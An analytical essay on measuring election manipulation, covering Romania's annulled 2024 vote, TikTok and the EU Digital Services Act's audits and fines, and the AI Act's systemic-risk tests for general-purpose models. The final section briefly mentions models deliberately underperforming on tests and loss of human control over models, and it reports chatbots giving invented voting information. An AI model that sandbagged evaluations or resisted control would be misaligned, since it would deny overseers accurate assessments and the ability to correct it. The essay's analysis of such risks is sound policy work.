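People most often cite the number of accounts involved. Quaritsch, in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, reports that Romanian intelligence found a coordinated campaign of more than 25,000 TikTok accounts, and that TikTok said it had banned over 26,000 accounts belonging to a network. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) cites a TikTok report of 27,217 accounts that operated through a seller of fake engagement and posted comments on a large scale to promote Georgescu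 and AUR, Simion's party. The totals are similar but may not refer to the same accounts. TikTok's report places its network in December 2024, after the first round, so the figure is weak evidence of what voters saw before they voted.

TikTok also reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, and more than 5,500 election-related items from late October onwards (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). Removal counts are hard to interpret because they rise both when there is more manipulation and when a platform looks harder for it.

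How many voters the campaign reached is harder to measure. PISM (2024), another Polish think tank, mentions TikTok promoters with more than 8 million followers in total, but one person can follow several of these accounts, some followers can't vote in Romania, and a follower may never see a given video.

Quaritsch reports that some influencers were paid to promote a candidate and did not disclose it. This is good evidence that someone bought promotion, but not of how many votes it changed. Missing labels are the easiest breach to verify, since anyone can open a video and check for a label. Quaritsch adds that political content on TikTok was mislabelled as entertainment.

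Romania's electoral systems also faced about 85,000 cyberattacks on election day, but PISM says that none succeeded, and the recount had confirmed the result. The dispute was therefore about how voters had made up their minds. No investigator measured how many votes the online campaign changed, or estimated what the result would have been without it.

### Manipulation, amplification and the outcome

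People arguing about the annulment often conflate whether manipulation occurred, whether TikTok's recommender system amplified it, and whether it decided the outcome. Being confident about the first does not settle the other two.

To establish manipulation, investigators need records that link accounts to a common operator, or contracts and bank transfers that link influencers to whoever paid them. A fair amount of such evidence existed. TikTok's report of fake accounts is particularly credible because it embarrasses the company, although TikTok also has an interest in showing that it catches such accounts.

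The evidence that a foreign state was responsible is much weaker. The declassified notes alleged interference by a foreign state actor, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), but Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". Albert also notes that some of the coordination was not necessarily illegal. He describes how organisers used the messaging service Telegram to send material to thousands of volunteers, and told them to personalise it before posting so that TikTok's filters would not flag it as spam.

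A criminal case now under way is unlikely to fill the gap. In August 2026 Romania's High Court cleared the way for a trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The allegations include a plan by Potra's group to infiltrate protests and provoke violence after the annulment (Mares, 2026, *Călin Georgescu va fi judecat pe fond*). Even convictions on that point would not show what persuaded people to vote for Georgescu in November.

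The campaigning organisation Global Witness tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. Albert considers it an open question how far manipulation caused this amplification, because a recommender system also promotes videos that real people enjoy. To separate the two causes, investigators would need TikTok's logs. With them, they could remove the fake accounts' likes and comments, run the ranking again and measure how much less often Georgescu's videos would have appeared. Outsiders can't do this, so the Commission's order to preserve data may be its most useful step.

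Nobody has measured the effect on the outcome, but we can work out how large it had to be. Suppose that manipulation gave Georgescu x percentage points, and that those votes would otherwise have gone to the other candidates in proportion to their actual results. Ciolacu finished third with 19.15%, about a quarter of all the votes that did not go to Georgescu, so he would have gained 0.25x. Georgescu would have missed the run-off if

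22.94 − x < 19.15 + 0.25x

which requires x to be above about 3.0. That is roughly 280,000 votes, or 13% of Georgescu's total. It is also only a sixth of the gap between his polling average and his result, so manipulation could have put him in the run-off even if other causes explain most of his rise.

Three points is still a large effect, twenty times the overall change in the previous section's example of a campaign chatbot. The large Facebook experiments detected no change in attitudes. But Georgescu was little known, so voters' opinions of him could shift more easily. An effect of three points is possible, but there is no good basis for saying how likely it is.

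A much smaller effect could have decided second place. Lasconi beat Ciolacu by about 0.03 percentage points, so if the campaign had taken slightly more votes from him than from her, it would have changed who faced Georgescu. Bad weather in a few towns could also have changed that. If a court annulled elections whenever an irregularity might have affected some part of the outcome, it could therefore annul almost any close election.

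### How much proof a court should need

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, addressed this problem in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). Investigators can often estimate the damage from irregularities in voting and counting by tallying the affected ballots or comparing a polling station with similar ones nearby. They can rarely estimate the damage from breaches of campaign rules. The TikTok campaign ran nationwide, so no unaffected district could serve as a baseline.

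The Venice Commission considers it too demanding to require proof that irregularities changed the result. It would allow annulment only where clearly established irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain what evidence convinced it, let the affected candidates respond, and not rely solely on classified intelligence. National standards differ, and the Commission's report lists Romania among the countries that seem to require a court to find it more likely than not that irregularities affected the result.

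The annulment is defensible under the looser test, at least if one accepts the intelligence notes, but it looks weak under the stricter one. According to Dobrescu's summary, the court ruled that manipulation distorted the vote but did not estimate by how much. Declassifying the notes let the public read the allegations but not check the data behind them.

Neither of the two European bodies cited in this dispute ruled on that evidence. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint mainly because the right to free elections he invoked covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The Venice Commission expressly declined to examine the facts or the ruling. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* says the ruling breached most of the principles in the commission's report,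 but that is the news site's interpretation.

### Three readings of the annulment

Ciolacu supported the annulment, and the National Liberal Party called it necessary. The best argument for it is that campaign rules are worthless if a candidate can break them, win and keep the result. The Venice Commission makes a similar point about gross violations, and adds that foreign interference may also threaten a state's sovereignty. A country can also repeat an election within months, but may have to live with a wrongly elected president for a full term.

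Critics reply that the judges cancelled more than 9 million votes based on what OSW calls "vague evidence", four days after confirming the same result. Lasconi, who had a real chance of winning the run-off, called the decision "trampling on democracy". Georgescu saw it as a judicial coup, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*. The politicians' reactions roughly match their interests, since the annulment gave Ciolacu's party a second chance and took away Lasconi's place in the run-off. Whatever their motives, the annulment harmed voters, because people who believed their vote was final learned that judges could cancel it over a campaign they may never have noticed.

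A third reading is that Georgescu won because many Romanians wanted a candidate like him, and the polls missed this support. The rerun gives this reading some support. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% in November 2024, and Simion alone won 41% in May 2025. If fake accounts had created most of the nationalist vote, it should have shrunk in the rerun, when TikTok had assigned 120 experts to the Romanian election and the Commission was watching closely.

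The rerun is a poor counterfactual, though. Anger at the annulment may have won Simion votes, the field of candidates had changed, and people the first campaign had persuaded could still vote in the second. The Venice Commission warns that a new election is never a real "repetition" because circumstances will have changed. The result is decent evidence that a large nationalist electorate existed, but we can't infer from it whether Georgescu would have got the last three points without manipulation.

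### Days for a court, years for a regulator

| Step | Days after the first round | What the body had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court confirms the result | 8 | Whether the result should stand after a recount |
| Constitutional Court annuls the election | 12 | Whether the campaign had made the vote unfair |
| Commission opens proceedings | 23 | Whether there was reason to suspect TikTok of a breach |
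| Rerun ends | 175 | Voters choose a president |
| Commission has still not decided, on 5 December 2026 | 741 | Whether TikTok managed election risks properly |

The Commission has no deadline for its investigation and can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global turnover, according to Fortune's *EU says it has ‘serious indications’ Russia used TikTok* (2024). In January 2026 it told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting facts and data. One of them, Dan Barna, replied that Europe needs to respond rapidly because the disinformation has already had its effect. In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results, as Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports.

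A Commission spokesman said in October that officials were still requesting evidence from TikTok and were also drawing on other European elections (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). In November the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed, but that finding concerns harm to users' mental health, not the election (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

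Some of the delay comes from the lack of a benchmark. Quaritsch points out that neither the DSA nor the Commission's guidelines specify what adequate protection of an election means in practice, and that the Commission has not yet issued any decision on platforms and elections. Even a final decision would leave open the largest question, who would have won, because the Commission can judge whether TikTok took reasonable precautions without answering it.

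The European Commission says its proceedings have already led TikTok to detect and label political accounts better. In March 2025, Romania's regulator also ran a stress test with platforms, authorities and civil society groups before the rerun. Measures like these require far less proof than an annulment. The Venice Commission recommends that authorities resolve complaints about access to the campaign before voting begins. Election officials could have checked Georgescu's videos for missing labels and questioned his declared budget of zero without estimating any effect on votes.

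## Risk assessments and audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to look for risks such as online election manipulation every year, before harm occurs, and to publish what they find. In Romania, judges had to decide within days, after the vote, whether such manipulation had spoiled an election. The Commission is still investigating TikTok's role in that election under the Act.

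The duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, counted 23 platforms and two search engines of this size in its second annual report. They include social networks, app stores, marketplaces, pornography sites and Wikipedia. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that smaller services have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce.

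### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with a risk assessment. Under Article 34 a company must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. The article lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being

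The Act covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company can't wait until someone has been hurt to assess a risk. The company must also consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk, and keep the supporting documents. It must do an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. TikTok skipped this step for TikTok Lite Rewards, a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and later withdrew the programme from the EU.

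Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Examples include age checks, warning labels and switching off autoplay for minors. The company must consider how each measure affects freedom of expression and other rights.

Article 37 requires the company to hire an outside firm each year to audit it and give an opinion on whether it has met each of its duties. The company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and it must publish that response along with the risk assessment and the audit.

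Article 40 gives researchers access to data from the services. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is already public on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is making early use of vetted access to find out whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

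Vetted researchers' access to platform data could matter more for measurement than the rest of the cycle. The academics who altered Facebook feeds in 2020 needed Meta's cooperation, and nobody outside TikTok could use its logs to separate real enthusiasm for Călin Georgescu from fake. But access has been slow to produce results. In July 2026 the European Board for Digital Services still said that access would strengthen future reports, and the Commission has pursued both X and the marketplace Temu over researchers' access to data, among other issues.

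The Act sets one of the six things a measurement needs, a time horizon of one year. It also simplifies a second, attribution, because each company answers only for its own service. It leaves companies to choose the indicators, baselines and counterfactuals.

### What the companies wrote about civic discourse

The public first saw these assessments in November 2024, and a second set appeared a year later. Two campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (2026), in *From First to Second Iteration*, compared what the companies had written about civic discourse and elections. They scored the second set on four benchmarks, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong):

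- **Design:** does the company examine its own ranking, advertising and payments to creators as possible causes of harm?
- **Breadth:** does it treat civic discourse as more than disinformation at election time?
- **Effectiveness:** could an outsider tell whether its countermeasures work?
- **Governance:** does it say who does the work, and whether outside advice changed anything?

| Company | Design | Breadth | Effectiveness | Governance |
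|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google (Search, YouTube) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No company reached a 4 on any criterion. Meta ranked last, partly because its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, even though Instagram's users are younger and political content there spreads largely through influencers. LinkedIn considered whether its design could make harm worse, but mostly concluded that its professional character protects it. TikTok described its recommender system more clearly than the others, but disclosed no negative findings about it.

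X shares the highest total with Google and LinkedIn because its report is well organised and covers a wider set of risks than most. But X is also the only company whose auditor had found it in breach of its risk duties in the first round. The scores are for the reports, so a company can score well even if its service is badly run. They are also judgements by campaigners, who publish the questions behind each benchmark but no rule for turning the answers into a number, so one-point differences between companies mean little.

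The low marks for effectiveness are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a report contains a number. Liberties and its partner found that the reports listed many countermeasures but gave none of the four kinds of figures needed to judge them.

The reports had no baselines. If a platform labels false claims about voting, readers need to know how many people saw such claims before it started labeling them.

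An amplification rate compares how often the ranking shows something with how often a neutral feed would show it. If a party's videos make up 4% of a chronological feed and 10% of the recommended one, the rate is 2.5.

Exposure diversity describes how varied one user's sources are. A common measure is

D = 1 / Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the feed that comes from source i. Someone who gets equal amounts from ten sources scores 10. Someone who gets 91% from one source and 1% from each of nine others scores about 1.2, although both people see ten sources.

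The reports also lacked counterfactuals, which platforms can produce more easily than anyone else because they routinely test new features on a random subset of users.

A company could object that nobody has agreed on the right value for any of these numbers. The European Board for Digital Services is also wary, writing that the risk category does not cover speech merely because it makes debate unpleasant, and that people have to tolerate lawful views they find controversial. Some civil society groups told the Board that hiding political content is itself a risk, so groups can disagree about whether a measure reduces harm or causes it. This lack of agreement is a good reason not to set a legal target for exposure diversity, but it is a poor reason to withhold the figure, since publishing it commits nobody to a view of how high it should be.

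### Two Board reports and a third round

The Act requires the Board to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent systemic risks and of best practices for mitigating them. The first came out in November 2025 and the second on 1 July 2026. Both list what companies do without calling any of it good practice, and both include a disclaimer that they are not guidance on how to comply. Liberties and its partner objected that the first report largely adopted the companies' own account, in which bad actors misuse a neutral service. They also feared that companies would infer from the lack of standards that small procedural improvements were enough.

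In the second report, the Board says that business models built on maximising engagement may lead companies to make risky design choices, but its election examples still mostly concern misuse, such as false voting dates, harassment of candidates and foreign manipulation. The report also includes risks that companies left out, if several independent experts or groups had corroborated them. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reads the report as showing that outsiders consistently found risks the companies had missed.

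The Board distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred, and its report covers only the risk. The report therefore doesn't show whether elections anywhere in the EU became more or less exposed to manipulation during the year.

Companies began publishing their third set of reports in late 2026, and not all of them are out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that the reports focus on child safety. Most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat, for instance, added risks about children under 13 getting onto the app and about criminals recruiting minors. So companies do change their reports when a regulator gives them something to measure themselves against. The Commission also has election guidelines and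 has put out for consultation a draft revision that takes account of generative AI. But as the Romanian case showed, the guidelines don't specify what adequate protection of an election means.

The new reports contain more numbers, though not always useful ones. TikTok disclosed that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the AI-made video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of AI-made videos if users had posted 80 million of them, but only 10% if they had posted 757 million.

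### Auditors who withhold their opinions

The audits could make up for weak self-assessment if auditors tested the companies' claims. Three large firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and most opinions on risk duties were favourable. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* found that auditors mainly checked procedures, such as whether a company had a documented process and had matched each risk to a countermeasure. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal rules on when to do an extra assessment before a launch, but they did not say whether any actual launch should have had one.

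The auditors' caution is understandable, because the law gives them little guidance. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, note that the Commission's audit rules require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold. The auditors therefore used a standard that came from financial auditing. They inspect documents, interview managers and watch procedures at a single point in time. This works for a ledger, which stays the same unless someone changes it, but a recommender system responds to its users and behaves differently for each of them.

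X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the exception. It gave negative opinions on X's compliance with its duties to assess how its own systems influence risks and to mitigate those risks. X had not properly analysed the influence of its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data. It told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but never produced it. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a countermeasure. It thought leaving the posts up might also create risk, and that X should have assessed both effects.

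X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on any duty under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the same duty. It says the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors mainly fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

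The stated reason has some force, but auditors always work from incomplete evidence, and they can state what evidence their opinion rests on. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the Act allows auditors to refuse to give an opinion. These refusals mean there is no independent view where one would be most useful. In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their risk duties. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing in those duties.

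Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit regimes require rotation to keep auditors independent. X may have had reasons it did not publish. But audits put little pressure on a company that can replace a critical auditor with one it can predict will stay silent, and other auditors will have noticed that FTI lost the client.

Companies sometimes keep an auditor that has criticised them. In the 2026 audit round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. Auditors can publicise a failing but can't force the company to fix it, and Pornhub still has no site-wide age checks.

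### Temu's chargers

On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the Digital Services Act's risk assessment duty. Consumer groups prompted the case. BEUC, which represents 45 of them, filed complaints in May 2024 and later published tests in which toys from Temu contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

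The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how officials built the case. They began with Temu's 2024 risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping and contained little evidence about the products sold on Temu. An independent testing organisation then bought products from the site for the Commission and had them tested. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained too much of a regulated chemical or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of illegal products.

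Temu breached the Act because it had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal goods, and it could have discovered this by running the same tests itself. It had also failed to examine whether its recommender system and the commissions it pays influencers helped unsafe products to spread. The Commission did not have to prove that these products had caused harm, such as house fires or injuries to children.

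Temu called the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), it argued that the decision concerned its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". That may be true, and the delay of about two years between the conduct and the decision is a weakness of the whole cycle. But Temu's argument does not rebut the finding about 2024.

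The announcement of the tests gives no sample sizes or exact percentages, and the testers selected the products. If they picked the ones that looked most dangerous, the results are a poor guide to the share of unsafe goods on Temu as a whole. Product tests can still refute an estimate that is far too low. Suppose a company claims that only 1% of its chargers are unsafe, and a tester buys 30 at random. If the claim were true, three or more chargers would fail in only about one in 300 such tests. Thirty chargers are enough to test that claim, whereas the trial described at the start needed 8 million people in each arm.

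The AliExpress decision two months later was similar. The Commission found that the company had overstated how well it removed illegal products and had not checked whether it had enough moderators. It also found that AliExpress had relied on a single number that did not properly measure whether moderation kept such products off the site. AliExpress replied that the fine did not take into account its "sound risk management framework" and the improvements it had made. The Temu case took 19 months from opening to fine and the AliExpress case took 28, so the TikTok election investigation, open for almost 24 months, is not unusually slow.

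A fined company has to submit a plan to fix the problem. The Board gives an opinion on the plan, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over transparency. The Board thought some of the measures in X's plan were insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after further clarifications, according to Jahangir. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

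### From chargers to elections

The Commission has not been able to do for TikTok what it did for Temu, and the reasons go beyond its investigators' diligence.

| What a measurement needs | A charger on Temu | A feed before an election |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | The charger breaks safety rules | No agreed definition of damaged civic discourse |
| Indicator | It passes or fails a laboratory test | What users see, or what voters believe |
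| Baseline | The legal limit serves instead | Feeds and opinions before the campaign, which few outsiders record |
| Counterfactual | Not needed to show that it is unsafe | The same campaign with a different ranking |
| Attribution | The tester bought it on Temu | Voters also watch television and talk to each other |
| Time horizon | Days or weeks | Weeks to decades |

A platform's feed, unlike a product such as a charger, differs from person to person, so an auditor can learn little about other people's feeds from one tester's. Solarova and colleagues propose using simulated users. Researchers would create accounts that behave like chosen kinds of people, then record and analyse what the platform shows them. An auditor could, for instance, set up two groups of accounts registered to 15-year-olds, one that watches football and one that watches make-up videos. If the two groups see different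 advertisements, the platform is probably targeting minors based on their behaviour, which the Act forbids.

The method tests what a system does instead of what the company writes about it, and the two can differ. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. The explanation "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this.

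Simulated users have weaknesses too. Small choices, such as how long each account watches, can change the conclusion, and a platform that recognised the accounts could treat them differently. For elections, the main weakness is that simulated users have no votes or opinions, so auditors could measure how often the feed shows a candidate, much as Global Witness did in Romania, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Auditors would also need a rule for how much exposure is excessive, because a popular candidate's videos should appear more often than an unpopular one's.

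Some questions about an election have a right answer, and investigators can use something close to a test purchase to check how platforms handle them. Besides looking for missing labels, an investigator could submit an advertisement with the wrong polling date and see whether the platform accepts it. Democracy Reporting International, a group that monitors elections, asked several chatbots ordinary questions about voting. It told the European Board for Digital Services that they gave inaccurate or invented information about candidates, procedures and who could vote, and that none consistently sent users to an official source. These tests leave out most of what people mean by civic discourse, but the Commission could set a pass mark for them now. A company that had never run them would then be in much the same position as Temu.

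### ChatGPT and the review of the Act

The chatbot tests will soon be legally relevant to OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks, reduce them, pay for audits and give researchers access to data. It will also have to publish a record of the advertisements it carries. OpenAI recently announced that advertisers could buy space in ChatGPT across Europe.

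The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT to search the web. Many conversations involve no search, and it is unclear how far the duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. An assessment limited to search results could leave out the effect seen in the persuasion experiments, where chatbots changed people's views through conversation.

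On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened an evaluation of the whole Act, which it aims to complete by November 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists some of the provisions under review, such as complaint handling and codes of conduct. Risk assessments and audits are not on the list, but the list may be incomplete.

The public has until 22 January 2027 to comment, a period that includes the Christmas holidays. In *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, Scott (2026) expects the review to be a formality. He argues that it should assess whether the Act makes people safer, which can't be judged from the size of the fines. He also reports that senior officials have told civil society groups to expect a smaller role in individual cases. The Temu case suggests this would be a mistake, because consumer groups complained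 first and published their own test results more than a year before the fine.

The evaluation will probably end too early to cover ChatGPT's reports. The first 19 services came under these duties in August 2023 and published their first assessments and audits 15 months later. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's would appear in the spring of 2028.

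## The EU AI Act's tests for systemic risk in general-purpose models

The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT as a service, and the AI Act covers the models underneath it. Both laws regulate systemic risk. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess how their services affect users and public life. Under the AI Act, developers of powerful general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks and work inside many products) mostly assess what the models can do, starting before the public uses them.

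### The definition and the compute threshold

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, a systemic risk must also meet three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

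Capabilities are hard to sum up in one number, so the Act uses an indicator. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

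Training compute is convenient for a regulator because developers know the figure and can forecast it before training starts. But it contains no information about use. Two models trained with the same compute count the same, even if ten researchers keep one on a private server and a billion people consult the other every week. Under one of the Act's recitals, thresholds should be strong predictors of both capabilities and systemic risk. Compute may well predict capabilities, but it is a much weaker guide to systemic risk.

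A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

### Four compulsory risks and a longer list

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, and lawyers disagree about what a signatory gains. Hacker and colleagues write that companies that follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, says that only harmonised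 standards can provide that presumption, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, support the briefing's view, since they state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

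- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

An appendix contains a much longer list that signatories only have to draw on when they look for further risks. It includes major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. It also covers illegal, hateful and false content. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. For example, a developer that concludes its model's effect on mental health is not specific to advanced capabilities does not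 have to assess that effect further.

For the four compulsory risks, signatories must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

Under the Code, developers gather background information, write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming. At least twenty working days is normally appropriate for designing, running and analysing a test, and outside evaluators must usually take part.

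The rules for evidence about society are far looser. The Code lists surveys, interviews and incident databases as examples of methods a company might use, and the final estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The clearest baseline in the Code is another model, because a developer can skip some of the work if its new model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The Code has no comparable baseline for the state of public debate before a release.

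### Harmful manipulation, from the laboratory to the electorate

Of the four compulsory risks, manipulation is closest to the election harms that platforms assess. The Code's description includes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people cannot tell they are being influenced.

One of OpenAI's persuasion tests in 2024 and early 2025 used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The model being tested wrote replies to the posts, and human raters scored these and real users' replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. Replies from the o1 model were rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90% of the time.

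The score is a rater's judgment of one written argument, and the rater may never have held the opinion in question. It doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The British experiment with GPT-4o did show this, but it measured only the average shift among the people reached, which is one term in the earlier formula for a candidate's change in vote share.

Measures of persuasive ability leave out reach, which can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one model shifts opinions by 12 points and reaches 1% of voters, while another shifts them by 6 points and reaches 20%. If the effects last equally long, the second model changes the overall vote ten times as much. A company that sorts models into tiers by persuasive ability would still treat the first as the greater risk.

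A test with one session can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations with the same chatbot might add up or people might tire of it. The eight-week field experiment that found little effect on political views suggests that multiplying a laboratory score is a poor way to estimate the total effect. Experiments also expose voters to one side for a few minutes, without the competing messages they would hear over months of a campaign, possibly from the same model.

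The Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk and requires monitoring after release. A developer could use its logs to count how many people discuss an election with the model and how often they return, but the Code lets developers choose their own monitoring methods.

Companies differ on whether to track manipulation as a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its internal rules for such capabilities, and the first version, published in December 2023, covered persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

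OpenAI's revised framework tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow shift in a population's beliefs will rarely meet those criteria, however large it becomes.

A decent argument for OpenAI's choice is that staff who investigate influence operations can see who is running a campaign and how many people it reaches, which no laboratory test records. But an investigation starts after release, whereas the earlier framework prohibited releasing a model that still scored "high" on persuasion with its safeguards in place. OpenAI also signed the Code about three months after the revision, so it has to assess manipulation for EU purposes whatever its own framework covers.

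### Discrimination and hallucination as test cases

Hacker and colleagues object to the AI Act's whole approach because it locates systemic risk in the capabilities of single models, whereas research on systemic risk in finance studies how institutions affect one another. Much of the dispute is about the word "specific" in the Act's definition. If it meant that a type of harm must be absent from older models, almost no risk would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Almost any risk would qualify if advanced models only had to have the relevant ability. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that an intermediate reading prevails, in which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones, so a risk that is equally high in both does not count.

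Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, fit this definition badly because they become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, but the legal problem comes from the downward trend. If the older model gave a million answers and the newer one gave 100 million, false answers would rise from 400,000 to 29 million at those rates, even though a test of the models would show an improvement. The total doesn't measure harm either, since people would otherwise have found some of their false information elsewhere. A lawyer could still argue that advanced models do more harm because their errors are more convincing, but Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow legal route at best.

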